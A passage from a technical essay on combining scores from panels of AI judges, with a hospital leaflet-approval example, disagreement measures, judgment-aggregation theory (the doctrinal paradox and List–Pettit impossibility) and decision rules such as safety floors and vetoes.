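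People whose ratings are pooled into one label sometimes apply different standards. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) uses a set of summaries that both experts and crowdworkers had rated. The same AI judge's scores correlated at 0.55 with the experts' ratings and at 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. The experts' ratings distinguished between the systems that wrote the summaries, while the crowdworkers' ratings depended mainly on which article a summary was about. An operator who merged the two groups' ratings would get a mediocre correlation with no indication of why.

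### Measuring a split

An operator who keeps the separate scores needs a way to find items that divide the judges. The standard deviation is the usual choice, but it can't distinguish a lone objection from other kinds of disagreement. The table shows three hypothetical panels of ten equally weighted judges.

| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Range | Judges below 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges each at 0.42, 0.56, 0.70, 0.84 and 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0 |
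| Five at 0.50 and five at 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| One at 0.10 and nine at 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 1 |

The first panel's scores are scattered, the second panel's form two camps, and the third panel has a single judge who objects strongly. The range (the highest score minus the lowest) is largest for the third panel. But the range depends on only two scores and tends to grow with the number of judges. If judges' errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, the expected range is about 0.10 for four judges and 0.15 for nine, even though the judges are equally consistent.

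Counting the judges who score below a fixed low cutoff finds strong objections directly, but the result depends on the cutoff the operator chooses. Judges with 15% of the weight scored leaflet B below 0.50, and none scored leaflet C that low. If the hospital raised the cutoff to 0.70, the share would still be 15% for B but would rise to 100% for C.

When judges split into two camps, a chart of their scores has two peaks. Statistical tests for two peaks need far more scores than most panels produce, so with a small panel it is easier to sort the scores and look for the largest gap. For leaflet B, the largest gap is 0.70, between the safety judge's 0.10 and the legal judge's 0.80. In the scattered panel, it is only 0.14.

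All of these measures describe a single item. Researchers more often report an agreement coefficient for a whole dataset, such as Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Observed disagreement is how much different judges' scores for the same item differ, and expected disagreement is how much scores picked at random from the whole dataset differ. Alpha is 1 if the judges always agree and 0 if they agree no more than by chance, and it can be negative.

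Alpha can be high even when judges split dangerously on an item. Suppose the hospital's judges agree exactly on 99 leaflets, whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, and split on one other as they did on leaflet B. Alpha for the 100 leaflets would be about 0.93, which most researchers would consider excellent. In the commit-message benchmark, alpha was a respectable 0.69 even though raters were at least two points apart on half of the items.

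A low alpha can be just as hard to interpret. Suppose five of six judges call every answer in a set safe and the sixth calls every answer unsafe. Two judges picked at random agree 67% of the time, but alpha is −0.20. Each judge is perfectly consistent, and the disagreement comes from the sixth applying a stricter standard rather than from guessing.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. Six AI judges answered yes-or-no questions about a chatbot's responses, some of which gave advice in regulated fields such as finance or helped with decisions such as hiring. In English, the judges agreed 74% of the time on whether these responses were safe, but alpha was −0.04. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of them unsafe, explaining that a language model should not give such advice, while the other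 judges were much more permissive.

The same six judges agreed far more about requests involving violence and other overt harms. Alpha was 0.90 on whether the chatbot had refused and 0.60 on whether its response was safe. Judges can see a refusal in the text, but to decide whether financial advice is safe, they need a view of what is acceptable. An operator who reports one agreement figure for the whole panel would miss this difference and would probably trust the panel too much on regulated advice.

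Many people who test judges don't correct for chance agreement. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) evaluated 21 judges and found that raw agreement, the usual measure, overstates how well judges tell good answers from bad ones. Corrected figures can also mislead, because they tend to be low when one label is rare. In the privacy study, the panel judged only about 11% of the candidate contradictions to be real, which lowered its agreement coefficients to 0.48 and 0.57.

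How much judges agree also depends on whether one compares averages or single items. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had three AI judges score writing by 32 models on 100 tasks. The average correlation between judges was 0.99 for their rankings of the models but 0.72 for their scores of individual pieces of writing. A stricter measure of agreement on the individual scores, which also penalises differences in leniency, was 0.67.

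Averaging alone can produce a contrast this large. Suppose that 72% of the variance in each judge's scores is shared by all the judges and 28% is specific to that judge. Averaging over 100 tasks reduces the judge-specific part to 0.28% of the original variance. If the models differ from each other about as much as single answers do, the correlation between the judges' averages is above 0.99. Near-perfect agreement about which model writes best is therefore weak evidence that the judges would agree about a single leaflet.

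Song and colleagues also found that absolute agreement was lowest on writing by the two best models, at 0.38 for the top one. This may be partly a statistical effect, since agreement coefficients fall when the items differ less in quality. It is still a problem for a panel that approves items, because the drafts it receives are often all fairly good.

None of these measures can detect a mistake that every judge makes, because the panel then looks as reliable as possible (*JuryProbe*, 2026).

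### Three causes of a split

AI judges can disagree because their scores contain random noise, because some are more competent or better informed than others, or because they apply different values. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (2024) similarly attributes divided votes among human judges in court to law that supports more than one outcome, complicated facts, and social or political controversy.

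To test for noise, the hospital can run the safety judge on leaflet B several more times. If the new scores are around 0.80, the first score was probably a misreading, and the hospital should use the average or median of the repeated runs. If the new scores stay near 0.10, noise is not the cause. Ordinary noise could hardly explain B's score, since the gap of 0.70 is 14 times the run-to-run variation of 0.05 assumed earlier.

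Most disagreement between models doesn't seem to come from random variation between runs. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for public-sector work in Germany, the standard deviation of scores for the same item was typically about 0.05 across ten runs of one judge, and 0.10 to 0.22 across three different judges. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a judge agreed with its own earlier verdict 86% of the time and with another judge's verdict 76% of the time.

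Rulings are noisier when the instructions leave judges more freedom. In the crisis exercise, judges that could only adjust a rulebook's answer changed 3% to 6% of outcomes on a second run. When the same judges ruled without the rulebook, they changed 14% to 16%. Epstein did not measure which rulings were right, so the steadier method isn't necessarily more accurate. A judge can also repeat a bias consistently. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that a preference for whichever answer comes first can decide the majority even after many runs.

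If the split persists, the next step is to read the judges' stated reasons and check them against the item. For example, if the safety judge writes that leaflet B fails to mention a dangerous drug interaction, a pharmacist can check in minutes whether the interaction exists and whether the leaflet warns of it. If the safety judge is right, the other judges lacked information or weren't checking for the problem, so their three high scores are not evidence against it.

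*AsymmetryZero* (2026) gives an example from mathematics. Five small models voted three to two against giving an answer credit. One of the two in favour argued that the answer's formula had the required substance, although it lacked the notation the marking scheme asked for. The three against listed the missing items, as a panel of larger models had done. The small models generally dissented more often than the larger ones, which suggests that unequal competence partly caused the split.

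Some gaps between scores arise because a judge uses only a few values on the scale. In a study of bar-exam marking, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5 out of 10, so two answers of nearly equal quality could score four points apart.

Changing the instructions can reveal a disagreement that the original scores didn't show. Song and colleagues had their judges score an investor pitch for a Chinese company that would sell after-school tutoring for profit. All three gave it more than 9 out of 10, and none mentioned that China had banned this business in 2021. The researchers then had each judge write down its knowledge of the field, its likely biases and its own criteria. The scores became 9.9, 6.5 and 3.7.

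The judge that gave 6.5 now pointed out the legal risk and contradictions between the financial projections. The judge that gave 9.9 wrote that the pitch turned the policy into a competitive advantage. Someone can check the arithmetic in the projections, so at least part of this disagreement has a right answer. A reader who saw only the average of 6.7 would think the pitch was fairly good and wouldn't know that the business is illegal.

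Adding knowledge increased agreement about educational and academic writing, where there are professional standards to recall, but slightly reduced it for literature. This is roughly what we would expect if disagreements in the first two fields came from missing information and those in literature came from taste.

Song and colleagues treat the original agreement as largely an illusion, which goes further than their evidence. They had no human ratings to show which scores were more accurate. Some of the new disagreement must also have come from letting each judge choose its own criteria, since giving the judges the same five headings raised the average correlation from about 0.24 to 0.62.

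### When everyone agrees on the facts

Judges who differ over values still disagree when they have the same information. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from an essay for a mock Thai bar exam. The candidate reached the right conclusions on a question of company law but never cited Section 1023/1, the provision that decides the case. Three trained examiners scored the answer 1, 7 and 8 out of 10. Three leading AI judges gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5.

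Everyone agreed that the conclusions were correct, and all three AI judges identified the section that the candidate had not cited. The marking rules allow 0 to 1 for a correct answer with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 for one with good reasoning, but they don't cover a missing citation. The strict examiner thought the omission was decisive, while the other two thought the candidate had made the point without naming the section. More marking practice would not show which of them is right, so the Bar Council would have to decide the rule.

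The AI judges' scores were close to the examiners' average of 5.3, but no examiner would have given those scores. The pass mark is roughly half, so a panel of these three AI judges would pass the answer without any sign of disagreement. Noise doesn't explain this, because the scores barely changed when the researchers ran the judges again.

A larger panel did not reproduce the strict examiner's view. That examiner had given the three answers with this omission 1, 1 and 2, but 22 of the 26 AI judges in the study gave them an average of 5 or more. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close, with an average of 2.3, and it gave one of the three 5.5. Across all 15 answers in the study, agreement (alpha) was 0.77 among the three leading AI judges and 0.36 among the examiners. Without the three contested answers, it was 0.79 and 0.73, so nearly all of the AI judges' apparent advantage came from not reproducing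 one legitimate disagreement among the examiners.

With only three examiners, the study is too small to show whether a third of Thai examiners share the strict view or very few do. If a third do, one would expect eight or nine of the 26 AI judges to take it. Still, the result shows that a panel can agree closely on a question that divides qualified people, and that an operator won't find such questions by looking only for splits among AI judges.

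The hospital can test whether the judges differ in their values by stating the disputed rule both ways. It might first tell all four judges that a leaflet may refer patients to a pharmacist for rare interactions, and then tell them that the leaflet must list every rare interaction. If the scores converge under each version, the judges had been filling a gap in the instructions differently. Someone responsible for patients should then choose the rule, because averaging the scores would settle the question without anyone considering it.

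### When the average is right

A judge that disagrees with all the others is often wrong. Acharya and colleagues designed their robust panel because one such broken judge can badly distort a mean. Even a working judge can raise mostly false alarms when real faults are rare, as MagicSchool's judges did. If 2% of the hospital's leaflets are dangerous, and the safety judge gives a very low score to 90% of those and 5% of the safe ones, only 27% of its objections are justified.

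But 27% is more than thirteen times the usual rate of danger. If a false approval is nine times as bad as a false rejection, the hospital needs a leaflet to be at least 90% likely to be safe before approving it. A leaflet that draws such an objection is only 73% likely to be safe, so the objection is a good reason not to approve it, even though such objections are usually wrong.

Throwing away isolated objections also loses many correct ones. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), several models looked for faulty steps in written reasoning. When a fault counted only if a majority of the models reported the same step, 86% to 93% of the counted faults were real, but the panel found only 38% to 63% of all the faults. Collecting every model's reports recovered most of the missed faults. More than one model may have noticed some of these faults but placed them at different steps, so they could have been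 less isolated than they appeared.

In other cases, the operator wants high scores to make up for a low one. Suppose a leaflet about a rare drug scores 0.95 for accuracy, 0.40 for clarity, 0.85 for legal compliance and 0.90 for safety. Its weighted average is 0.76, and the hospital may be glad to approve a leaflet that is accurate and safe but unclear. An average hides an objection only if the people who chose the weights would have decided differently after seeing the separate scores.

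Disagreement is also normal in a good panel. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often independent judges would appear divided on a yes-or-no question. With 20 judges that are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet at least two judges vote on each side in about 61% of cases. By the same reasoning, a panel of four such judges has at least one dissenter on 34% of items, so a hospital that held back a leaflet whenever any judge dissented would hold back about a third of them.

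If the judges are less than 80% accurate, a large enough panel is divided more often than its majority is right. At 70% accuracy, this happens with 14 or more judges. The size of the majority is still useful evidence. A panel of 14 of these judges is right about 94% of the time overall, but only 85% of the time when it splits eight to six. A narrow vote should therefore lower an operator's confidence in the decision, but it is not a sign that the panel has failed.

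A wide spread in the judges' scores doesn't always mean the verdict is unstable. Epstein recorded how far apart the panel's four judges were on each ruling and found that this didn't predict which rulings were unstable. This may be because judges who disagree in the same way on every run produce the same combined result each time. Spread can help find an objection worth reading, but repeated runs are better for finding unstable verdicts.

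Sasahara and colleagues assume that the question has a right answer and that each vote is either right or wrong. Whether two drugs interact is such a question, but whether a policy is fair usually isn't, and their model excludes questions of that kind. Voting also erases the difference between a safety score of 0.65 and one of 0.10, because both count as a no. The researchers make an exception for severity, advising that a minority's warning about a potentially serious risk stay visible even when the system presents a single answer.

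## Voting on each criterion or on the overall verdict

Each of the hospital's four judges scores a single concern. In many other panels, every judge scores several criteria. The operator must then also decide whether to pool the judges' scores on each criterion and then apply the approval rule, or to have each judge reach a verdict and then pool the verdicts.

Suppose three judges score a leaflet for accuracy and safety, and the hospital requires at least 0.6 on both.

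| | Accuracy | Safety | Would this judge approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Judge 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | No |
| Judge 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | No |
| Panel | 0.7 (average) | 0.7 (average) | No (majority) |

The leaflet averages 0.7 on both criteria, so it passes if each criterion is judged by its average score. But only one of the three judges would approve it, so it fails if they vote on the overall verdict.

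The order makes no difference if the hospital uses only averages. The judges' own averages are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and their mean is 0.7, the same as the mean of the two criterion averages. The order can matter once the procedure includes a minimum, a median or a pass mark.

| Rule across criteria | Rule across judges | Pooling each criterion first | Combining each judge's scores first |
|---|---|---|---|
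| Mean | Mean | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Minimum | Mean | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Mean | Median | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Minimum | Median | 0.90 | 0.30 |

In the last row, the same six scores give either 0.90 or 0.30. With the minimum across criteria and the mean across judges, pooling each criterion first always gives a result at least as high as combining each judge's scores first. A judge's minimum is never above its score on any criterion, so the average of the minimums can't be above the average for any criterion.

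The choice also matters for checklists. *DLawBench* has three judges score a legal memo by the share of requirements they think it meets, then takes the median score. Suppose there are three requirements, and each judge credits two but leaves out a different one. Every judge's score, and so the median, is 0.67. A majority vote on each requirement would credit all three and give the memo a 1. If each judge credited only one requirement, different from the other judges' picks, the median would be 0.33 and the majority votes would give the memo a 0.

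### The doctrinal paradox and the discursive dilemma

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to this problem in 1986, in courts with several judges. In one of their examples, three judges decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract, which requires both a valid contract and behaviour that breached it. One judge accepts both points, one accepts only that the contract was valid, and one accepts only that the behaviour was a breach. Two of the three judges accept each point, so a court that votes point by point finds the defendant liable. Only one judge thinks the defendant is liable, so a court that votes on the outcome does not. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox.

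The philosopher Philip Pettit argued that any group that bases decisions on shared reasons can face the same problem, which he called the discursive dilemma. The group can follow the majority on every question and risk contradicting itself, or it can stay consistent and sometimes override the majority on a question.

*Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives an example in which voting on each criterion leads to a decision that every voter opposes. Three employees are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do it only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects one of these conditions, and no two reject the same one. Every condition therefore has a majority, even though all three employees would vote against the plan. A panel of AI judges that votes on each criterion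 can likewise approve an item that every judge would reject.

The possible gap between support for each criterion and support for the whole item grows with the number of criteria. Suppose a panel votes on three criteria, and a separate group of 20% of the judges rejects each one. Every criterion has 80% support, but only 40% of the judges accept all three. With five criteria and five such groups, each criterion still has 80% support, but no judge accepts all five. In general, if each of c criteria has support from a share a of the judges, the share that accepts all of them can be as low as 1 − c(1 − a), or zero if that number is negative. A rubric with ten criteria therefore needs more than 95% support on each one to guarantee that most judges accept the whole item.

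Such conflicts can be common. In *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, List (2002) calculates how often majorities accept each of two criteria but reject the verdict that follows from them. If each judge is equally likely to accept both criteria, only the first, only the second or neither, independently of the other judges, the conflict arises for 9% of items with three judges and 25% with 31. If hardly any judge rejects both criteria and the other three views are equally common, the figures rise to 22% with three judges and 62% with 11.

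### List and Pettit's impossibility theorem

One might hope that some rule other than majority voting would avoid the contradiction. List and Pettit proved that no rule can meet all six of these conditions when the questions include two criteria and whether the item meets both:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of consistent views that the judges could hold.
- Anonymity: swapping the views of any two judges never changes the result.
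- Systematicity: the panel's answer to a question depends only on the judges' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.
- Completeness: for every statement, the panel accepts either the statement or its opposite.
- Consistency: the panel never accepts both a statement and its opposite.
- Deductive closure: the panel accepts everything that follows logically from the statements it accepts.

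The proof uses the three judges who scored the leaflet. Two accept that it is accurate, two accept that it is safe, and two accept that it is not both accurate and safe. Anonymity means that only the number of judges who accept a statement can matter. Systematicity means that the same number must lead to the same result for every statement. So the panel must accept all three statements or reject all three.

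If the panel accepts all three claims, it holds that the leaflet is accurate and safe but not both, which is a contradiction. If it rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept that the leaflet is both accurate and safe, which implies that the leaflet is accurate, a claim the panel has rejected. The argument extends to any larger odd number of judges by adding pairs in which one judge accepts both criteria and the other accepts neither. With an even number of judges, an equal split on whether the leaflet meets both criteria is enough to produce a contradiction.

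Like Arrow's theorem, this one rules out a perfect method but not useful ones. Unequal weights violate anonymity, but they don't necessarily prevent the contradiction. If the three judges have weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, any two of them still outweigh the third, so the weighted votes produce the same contradiction.

A vote on the overall verdict can produce a visible contradiction only if the panel also gives reasons. If the hospital rejected the leaflet by such a vote and then reported the majority view on each criterion, it would tell its writers that the leaflet was accurate and safe but failed because it was not both.

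### What each way out gives up

Philosophers call deciding by criteria the premise-based procedure. It gives up systematicity because the panel votes on accuracy and safety and derives the verdict from the results, ignoring what the judges think of the leaflet as a whole. The hospital can then give its writers reasons for the verdict, but it may approve a leaflet that most or all of the judges would reject.

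Bovens and Rabinowicz point out in *Democracy and Argument* that the result also depends on how finely the rubric divides the criteria. Suppose a leaflet is acceptable on drug interactions if the drug has no dangerous ones or if the leaflet warns of them adequately. One judge thinks only the first condition is met, another thinks only the second is, and a third thinks neither is. If the rubric has a single item for interactions, the leaflet passes by two votes to one. If it has separate items for the drug and the warning, a majority votes against each, so the leaflet fails.

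The conclusion-based procedure counts only the judges' overall verdicts, so it produces no collective answer on the individual criteria. Two of the three judges reject the example leaflet, but they disagree about what is wrong with it, so the hospital can't tell its writers which fault to correct.

An operator can also put the questions in a fixed order. *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* (Dietrich and List, 2007) studies procedures in which the group votes on each question in turn unless its earlier answers settle it. If the panel votes on accuracy and then safety, it accepts both and must approve the leaflet. If it votes on approval and then accuracy, it rejects the leaflet but finds it accurate, so it must conclude that the leaflet is unsafe, although two of the three judges consider it safe. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose the verdict. Voting on the criteria first at least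 prevents the vote on approval from determining the panel's conclusion about safety.

Distance-based methods find the consistent set of answers closest to the judges' own. One way to measure distance is to count the answers each judge would have to change. Suppose three of seven judges accept both criteria, two accept only accuracy and two accept only safety.

| Panel's answers | Answers the judges would have to change |
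|---|---|
| Accurate, safe, approve | 8 |
| Accurate, unsafe, reject | 10 |
| Inaccurate, safe, reject | 10 |
| Inaccurate, unsafe, reject | 13 |

The method approves the leaflet, in effect by overturning the narrowest majority, the four-to-three vote against approval. The panel's answer about safety can now change because judges changed their minds about accuracy, which violates systematicity. Another weakness is that the method can produce ties. With the original three judges, each of the first three rows needs four changes, so the method needs a further rule to decide between approving and rejecting.

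Supermajorities are another way to avoid contradictions. Dietrich and List proved that if every statement needs the same quota, the accepted statements are always consistent when the quota is above (k − 1)/k of the judges. Here k is the size of the largest set of statements that can't all be true together but could be if any one were removed. For the leaflet, that set is "it is accurate", "it is safe" and "it should be rejected", so k = 3 and the quota must be above two thirds. List and Pettit reported an earlier version in which k was the total number of questions, which can require a higher quota than necessary.

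To see why this works, suppose more than two thirds of the judges accept each of those three statements. Fewer than a third then reject each one, so the judges who reject at least one can't make up the whole panel. At least one judge must therefore accept all three, which a consistent judge cannot do.

However, the panel often reaches no decision under this quota. With three judges, the quota requires all three to agree, and no statement about the leaflet has unanimous support. With nine judges, it requires seven. If seven pass the leaflet on accuracy and seven pass it on safety, but only five pass it on both, the panel accepts each criterion but reaches no decision on approval. The quota also rises with the number of criteria. If approval requires meeting ten criteria, k is 11 and the quota must be above 91%.

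The quotas can also differ between statements. Under Dietrich and List's conditions, only one set of quotas would always give the leaflet panel complete and consistent answers. The panel must find that the leaflet meets a criterion if every judge agrees that it does, and that it fails the criterion if even one judge disagrees. Because each judge then has a veto on each criterion, the order of combining no longer matters, but the panel makes many false rejections, as it does under the minimum rule.

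List and Pettit describe two more possibilities. A group can give one member the authority to decide, as Cloudflare does with its coordinating model. Or the judges' views may follow a pattern that rules out contradictions. This happens when the judges can be ordered so that, on every question, all those voting yes are on one side and all those voting no are on the other. The majority of an odd-numbered panel then always agrees with the middle judge, whose views are consistent. Judges that differ only in strictness fit this pattern. A panel of similar models may therefore rarely produce the paradox, but this doesn't show that its verdicts are right.

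### Which order finds the truth more often

If an item's quality is a matter of fact, one can compare how often the two procedures reach the right verdict. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006) made this comparison in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, using the assumptions of Condorcet's jury theorem. Their example in *Democracy and Argument* is a university department voting on whether a colleague deserves a permanent post, which requires both good teaching and good research. Each voter judges each criterion correctly with probability p, and all errors are independent, including one voter's errors on the two criteria.

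Let p be the probability that a single voter judges a criterion correctly, and M the probability that a majority does. If the candidate meets both criteria, voting on each criterion gives the right result with probability M². In a vote on the overall verdict, each voter approves the candidate with probability p², and more than half must approve. If the candidate meets only one criterion, voting on each criterion wrongly approves it with probability M(1 − M), and a single voter wrongly approves it with probability p(1 − p). The table shows how often each procedure is right when p = 0.7.

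| The item meets | By criterion, 3 judges | By verdict, 3 judges | By criterion, 9 judges | By verdict, 9 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both criteria | 61% | 49% | 81% | 48% |
| One criterion | 83% | 89% | 91% | 98% |
| Neither | 95% | 98% | 99% | Over 99% |

Voting by criterion is better than voting by verdict for good items and worse for bad ones. List shows that this doesn't depend on the particular numbers. If most judges accept an item on both criteria, most judges accept it on each one. So when every vote is decided by majority, voting by verdict never approves an item that voting by criterion rejects.

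Adding judges makes the verdict-based procedure better at approving good items only if each judge is accurate enough. A judge has to be right about both criteria to approve a good item, which happens with probability p². This is above 0.5 only if p is above about 0.71. If p is between 0.5 and 0.71, a large enough panel rejects almost every good item. The threshold rises to 0.79 with three criteria and 0.93 with ten, so judges that are right 90% of the time on each of ten criteria would usually reject good work.

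Which procedure is right more often overall depends on how common good items are. With three judges and p = 0.7, both procedures are right about 81% of the time if each criterion holds for half of the items, independently of the other. If each holds for 90% of items, voting by criterion is right 66% of the time and voting by verdict 56%. If each holds for 20%, voting by criterion is right 90% of the time and voting by verdict 93%. Bovens and Rabinowicz found that voting by criterion is usually better, and that voting by verdict does best when there are few voters, their accuracy is low and few candidates qualify.

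They left open how the choice depends on how bad each of the two mistakes is. Take 1,000 leaflets, three judges with p = 0.7, and criteria that each hold for 90% of leaflets. Compared with voting by criterion, voting by verdict avoids about 10 false approvals but adds about 105 false rejections. It is better only if a false approval is more than about ten times as bad as a false rejection. At the hospital's ratio of nine, voting by criterion would be slightly better.

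Voting on the overall verdict also produces some correct rejections by luck. Judges may reject an unsafe leaflet because they wrongly think it is inaccurate. Bovens and Rabinowicz prove that voting on each criterion is always at least as good if a verdict counts as right only when the reasons for it are also right. The reasons matter when a hospital sends rejected leaflets back for revision, because a writer who is told that an unsafe leaflet is inaccurate will try to fix its accuracy instead of its safety.

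These figures probably exaggerate the difference for AI panels, because they assume that a judge's errors on one criterion don't affect its errors on another. A model that misreads a leaflet may misjudge both its accuracy and its safety. List shows that the two procedures always agree in the extreme case where each judge is right about one criterion exactly when it is right about the other.

### Do the results carry over to scores?

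List and Pettit's theorem concerns yes-or-no judgments, but Dietrich and List (2026) show in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that the same problem often arises with numerical scores, even though scores leave room for compromise. In one example, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output, which must equal the product of the other two.

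| | Output per worker (euros) | Workers | Total output (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Average | 103,000 | 30 million | 3,016 billion |

Each expert's estimates are consistent, but multiplying the first two medians gives 2,756 billion instead of 2,900 billion, and multiplying the first two averages gives 3,090 billion instead of 3,016 billion.

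Dietrich and List prove a general theorem for problems like this, where the answers to three or more questions constrain each other. No rule can meet all of these conditions at once: it accepts any consistent judgments and always returns consistent ones, treats the judges alike, favours neither side when the panel splits between two sets of answers, decides each question only from the judges' answers to that question, and keeps its result when another judge switches to that result.

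When the overall score is a weighted average of the criteria scores, averaging across judges breaks only the last of these conditions. Suppose half the judges give an item 0.4 and half give it 0.8, for an average of 0.6. If a judge moves from 0.4 to 0.6, the average rises, although the judge has only adopted the panel's score. That seems a minor drawback, since averaging keeps the panel's overall score consistent with its scores on the criteria. A hospital that uses the same criteria weights for every judge and averages across judges can combine the scores in either order and get the same result.

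Some yes-or-no decisions depend on more than one cutoff, such as a rule that requires 0.6 on both accuracy and safety, or any rule that adds a minimum score for one criterion. However finely its judges score, the hospital then has to choose whether to combine their scores on each criterion first or have each judge reach an overall verdict first.

In theory, the median has a further advantage for large panels. Suppose the judges are independent and equally reliable, and each overestimates a score less than half the time and underestimates it less than half the time. Dietrich and List prove that the panel's medians then become more accurate as judges join, approaching certainty on every question. Since the true answers are consistent, the contradictions disappear too. But adding AI judges is unlikely to have this effect if they share as many errors as Kohli's did. Judges that are usually too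 generous also violate the assumption about overestimating. Earlier work that Dietrich and List cite corrects for this bias by using a score ranked below the median.

### What AI judges disagree about

The choice of order also depends on whether AI judges disagree mainly about how well a response meets each criterion or about how much each criterion matters. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 models compare 50,013 pairs of chatbot responses. Each model chose the better response overall and, in separate prompts, judged which had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail.

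Pairs of judges agreed on 91.9% of the attribute comparisons when they chose the same winner and on 85.9% when they chose different winners. In one case, 19 judges split eight to eleven over two home workout plans. All 19 found one plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer found the other more insightful. They apparently disagreed about whether specificity or insight mattered more.

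These percentages exclude two models that strongly favoured responses based on their position, and every comparison in which a judge changed its answer when the responses were swapped. Including the two models lowers the 85.9% to 83.6%. The exclusions remove many uncertain judgments, so the remaining ones probably agree more than a typical set of scores would.

Other evidence suggests that the judges weigh attributes differently. Cao and colleagues looked at cases in which two judges both had clear views on at least 20 attributes and agreed on all of them. The judges still chose different winners in 14.5% of these cases, compared with about 26% in the whole collection. Some of these judges may instead have disagreed about an attribute that the comparison left out.

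Cao and colleagues also estimated how much weight each judge gave each attribute by fitting a model that predicts the judge's overall choices from its attribute judgments. Fitting the model to different halves of one judge's data gave similar weights, but the weights varied between judges. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, gave empathy more weight than correctness.

An operator who pools overall verdicts therefore also pools the models' own priorities. If the hospital asks each judge whether to approve a leaflet, one may reject it for being cold and another for being vague, although the hospital might care much more about doses. Pooling the scores on each criterion and then applying the hospital's own weights and minimums lets the hospital decide how much each criterion matters. Cao and colleagues' results support this approach. They kept each judge's attribute judgments and used labels from people,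 other AI models or benchmarks to learn new weights. Average agreement with those labels on new pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. Without one dataset whose labels were unusually predictable, the gain was 4.0 points.

Putting the priorities in the prompt was less reliable than reweighting the attributes. When Cao and colleagues gave four judges a rubric with the six most important attributes, all four agreed with the labels more often. But reweighting the same six attributes did better for three of the judges and about equally well for the fourth. The rubric also moved one judge's estimated weights further from the target, even though its choices improved. Listing the criteria in a prompt doesn't fix how the model trades them off.

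The case for pooling by criterion is weaker for factual questions. When judges chose different winners, they agreed 91.5% of the time on which response was more harmful, but only 64.2% of the time on factual accuracy and 66.0% on the correctness of the final answer. Random choices would agree about half the time. If the hospital's judges disagree about whether a dose is right, better weights won't help, and the hospital would need a pharmacist or a reliable reference.

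Two judges can also agree that one leaflet is safer than another but disagree about whether either is safe enough, since a comparison doesn't show how strict a judge is. The hospital still needs to calibrate each judge's safety scores before applying a pass mark of 0.6. Because Cao and colleagues adjusted each judge separately, their results don't show whether pooling by criterion leads a panel to better decisions than pooling verdicts.

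An operator who stores every judge's score on every criterion can calculate the decision both ways without running the models again. The operator can then list the items that pass when the judges vote on each criterion but fail when they vote on the overall verdict. The three-judge leaflet would be on that list, and a pharmacist could check whether its two low scores point to real faults.

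## Rules that act on disagreement

Storing every judge's scores helps only if the operator uses them. The hospital could let one very low score block a leaflet, lower the combined score when the judges disagree, or ask a person to decide. The table shows the results of applying the plain weighted mean and six other rules to the three leaflets, using the same weights as before.

| Rule | Leaflet A | Leaflet B | Leaflet C |
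|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of at least 0.70 | Approve (0.72) | Approve (0.78) | Reject (0.68) |
| The same, with a safety floor of 0.40 | Approve | Reject | Reject |
| Weighted vote with vetoes (ELECTRE) | Approve | Reject | Approve |
| Mean minus 0.5 standard deviations, at least 0.70 | Approve (0.71) | Reject (0.63) | Reject (0.68) |
| Approve, reject or refer | Approve | Refer | Refer |
| Two groups of judges must each average 0.70 (lower average shown) | Approve (0.70) | Reject (0.50) | Reject (0.68) |
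| Mean of at least 0.70, or one score of 0.95 or more (golden ticket) | Approve | Approve | Reject |

### Floors and vetoes

With a safety floor of 0.40, the hospital approves a leaflet only if:

S ≥ 0.70 and the safety score ≥ 0.40

The floor gives the safety judge a veto, which its weight of 0.15 could not provide. Above the floor, the scores combine as before, so good prose can still make up for a safety score of 0.45.

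A floor well below the pass mark is also much less sensitive to noise than the minimum rule. If the safety judge's scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, a leaflet that deserves 0.70 will almost never score below 0.40, though one that deserves 0.45 will about 16% of the time.

The main danger is a judge that is badly wrong. The safety judge from the earlier example gives a very low score to 90% of dangerous leaflets and 5% of safe ones. If 20 of 1,000 leaflets are dangerous and all 1,000 would otherwise pass, the floor stops 18 dangerous leaflets and 49 safe ones. If a false approval is nine times as bad as a false rejection, the floor prevents 162 units of harm and causes 49. It would cause more harm than it prevents if the judge wrongly objected to more than about 17% of safe leaflets. If all four judges had floors, their false alarms would add up, as they do under the minimum rule.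 The hospital should therefore give a floor only to judges whose objection ought to be decisive.

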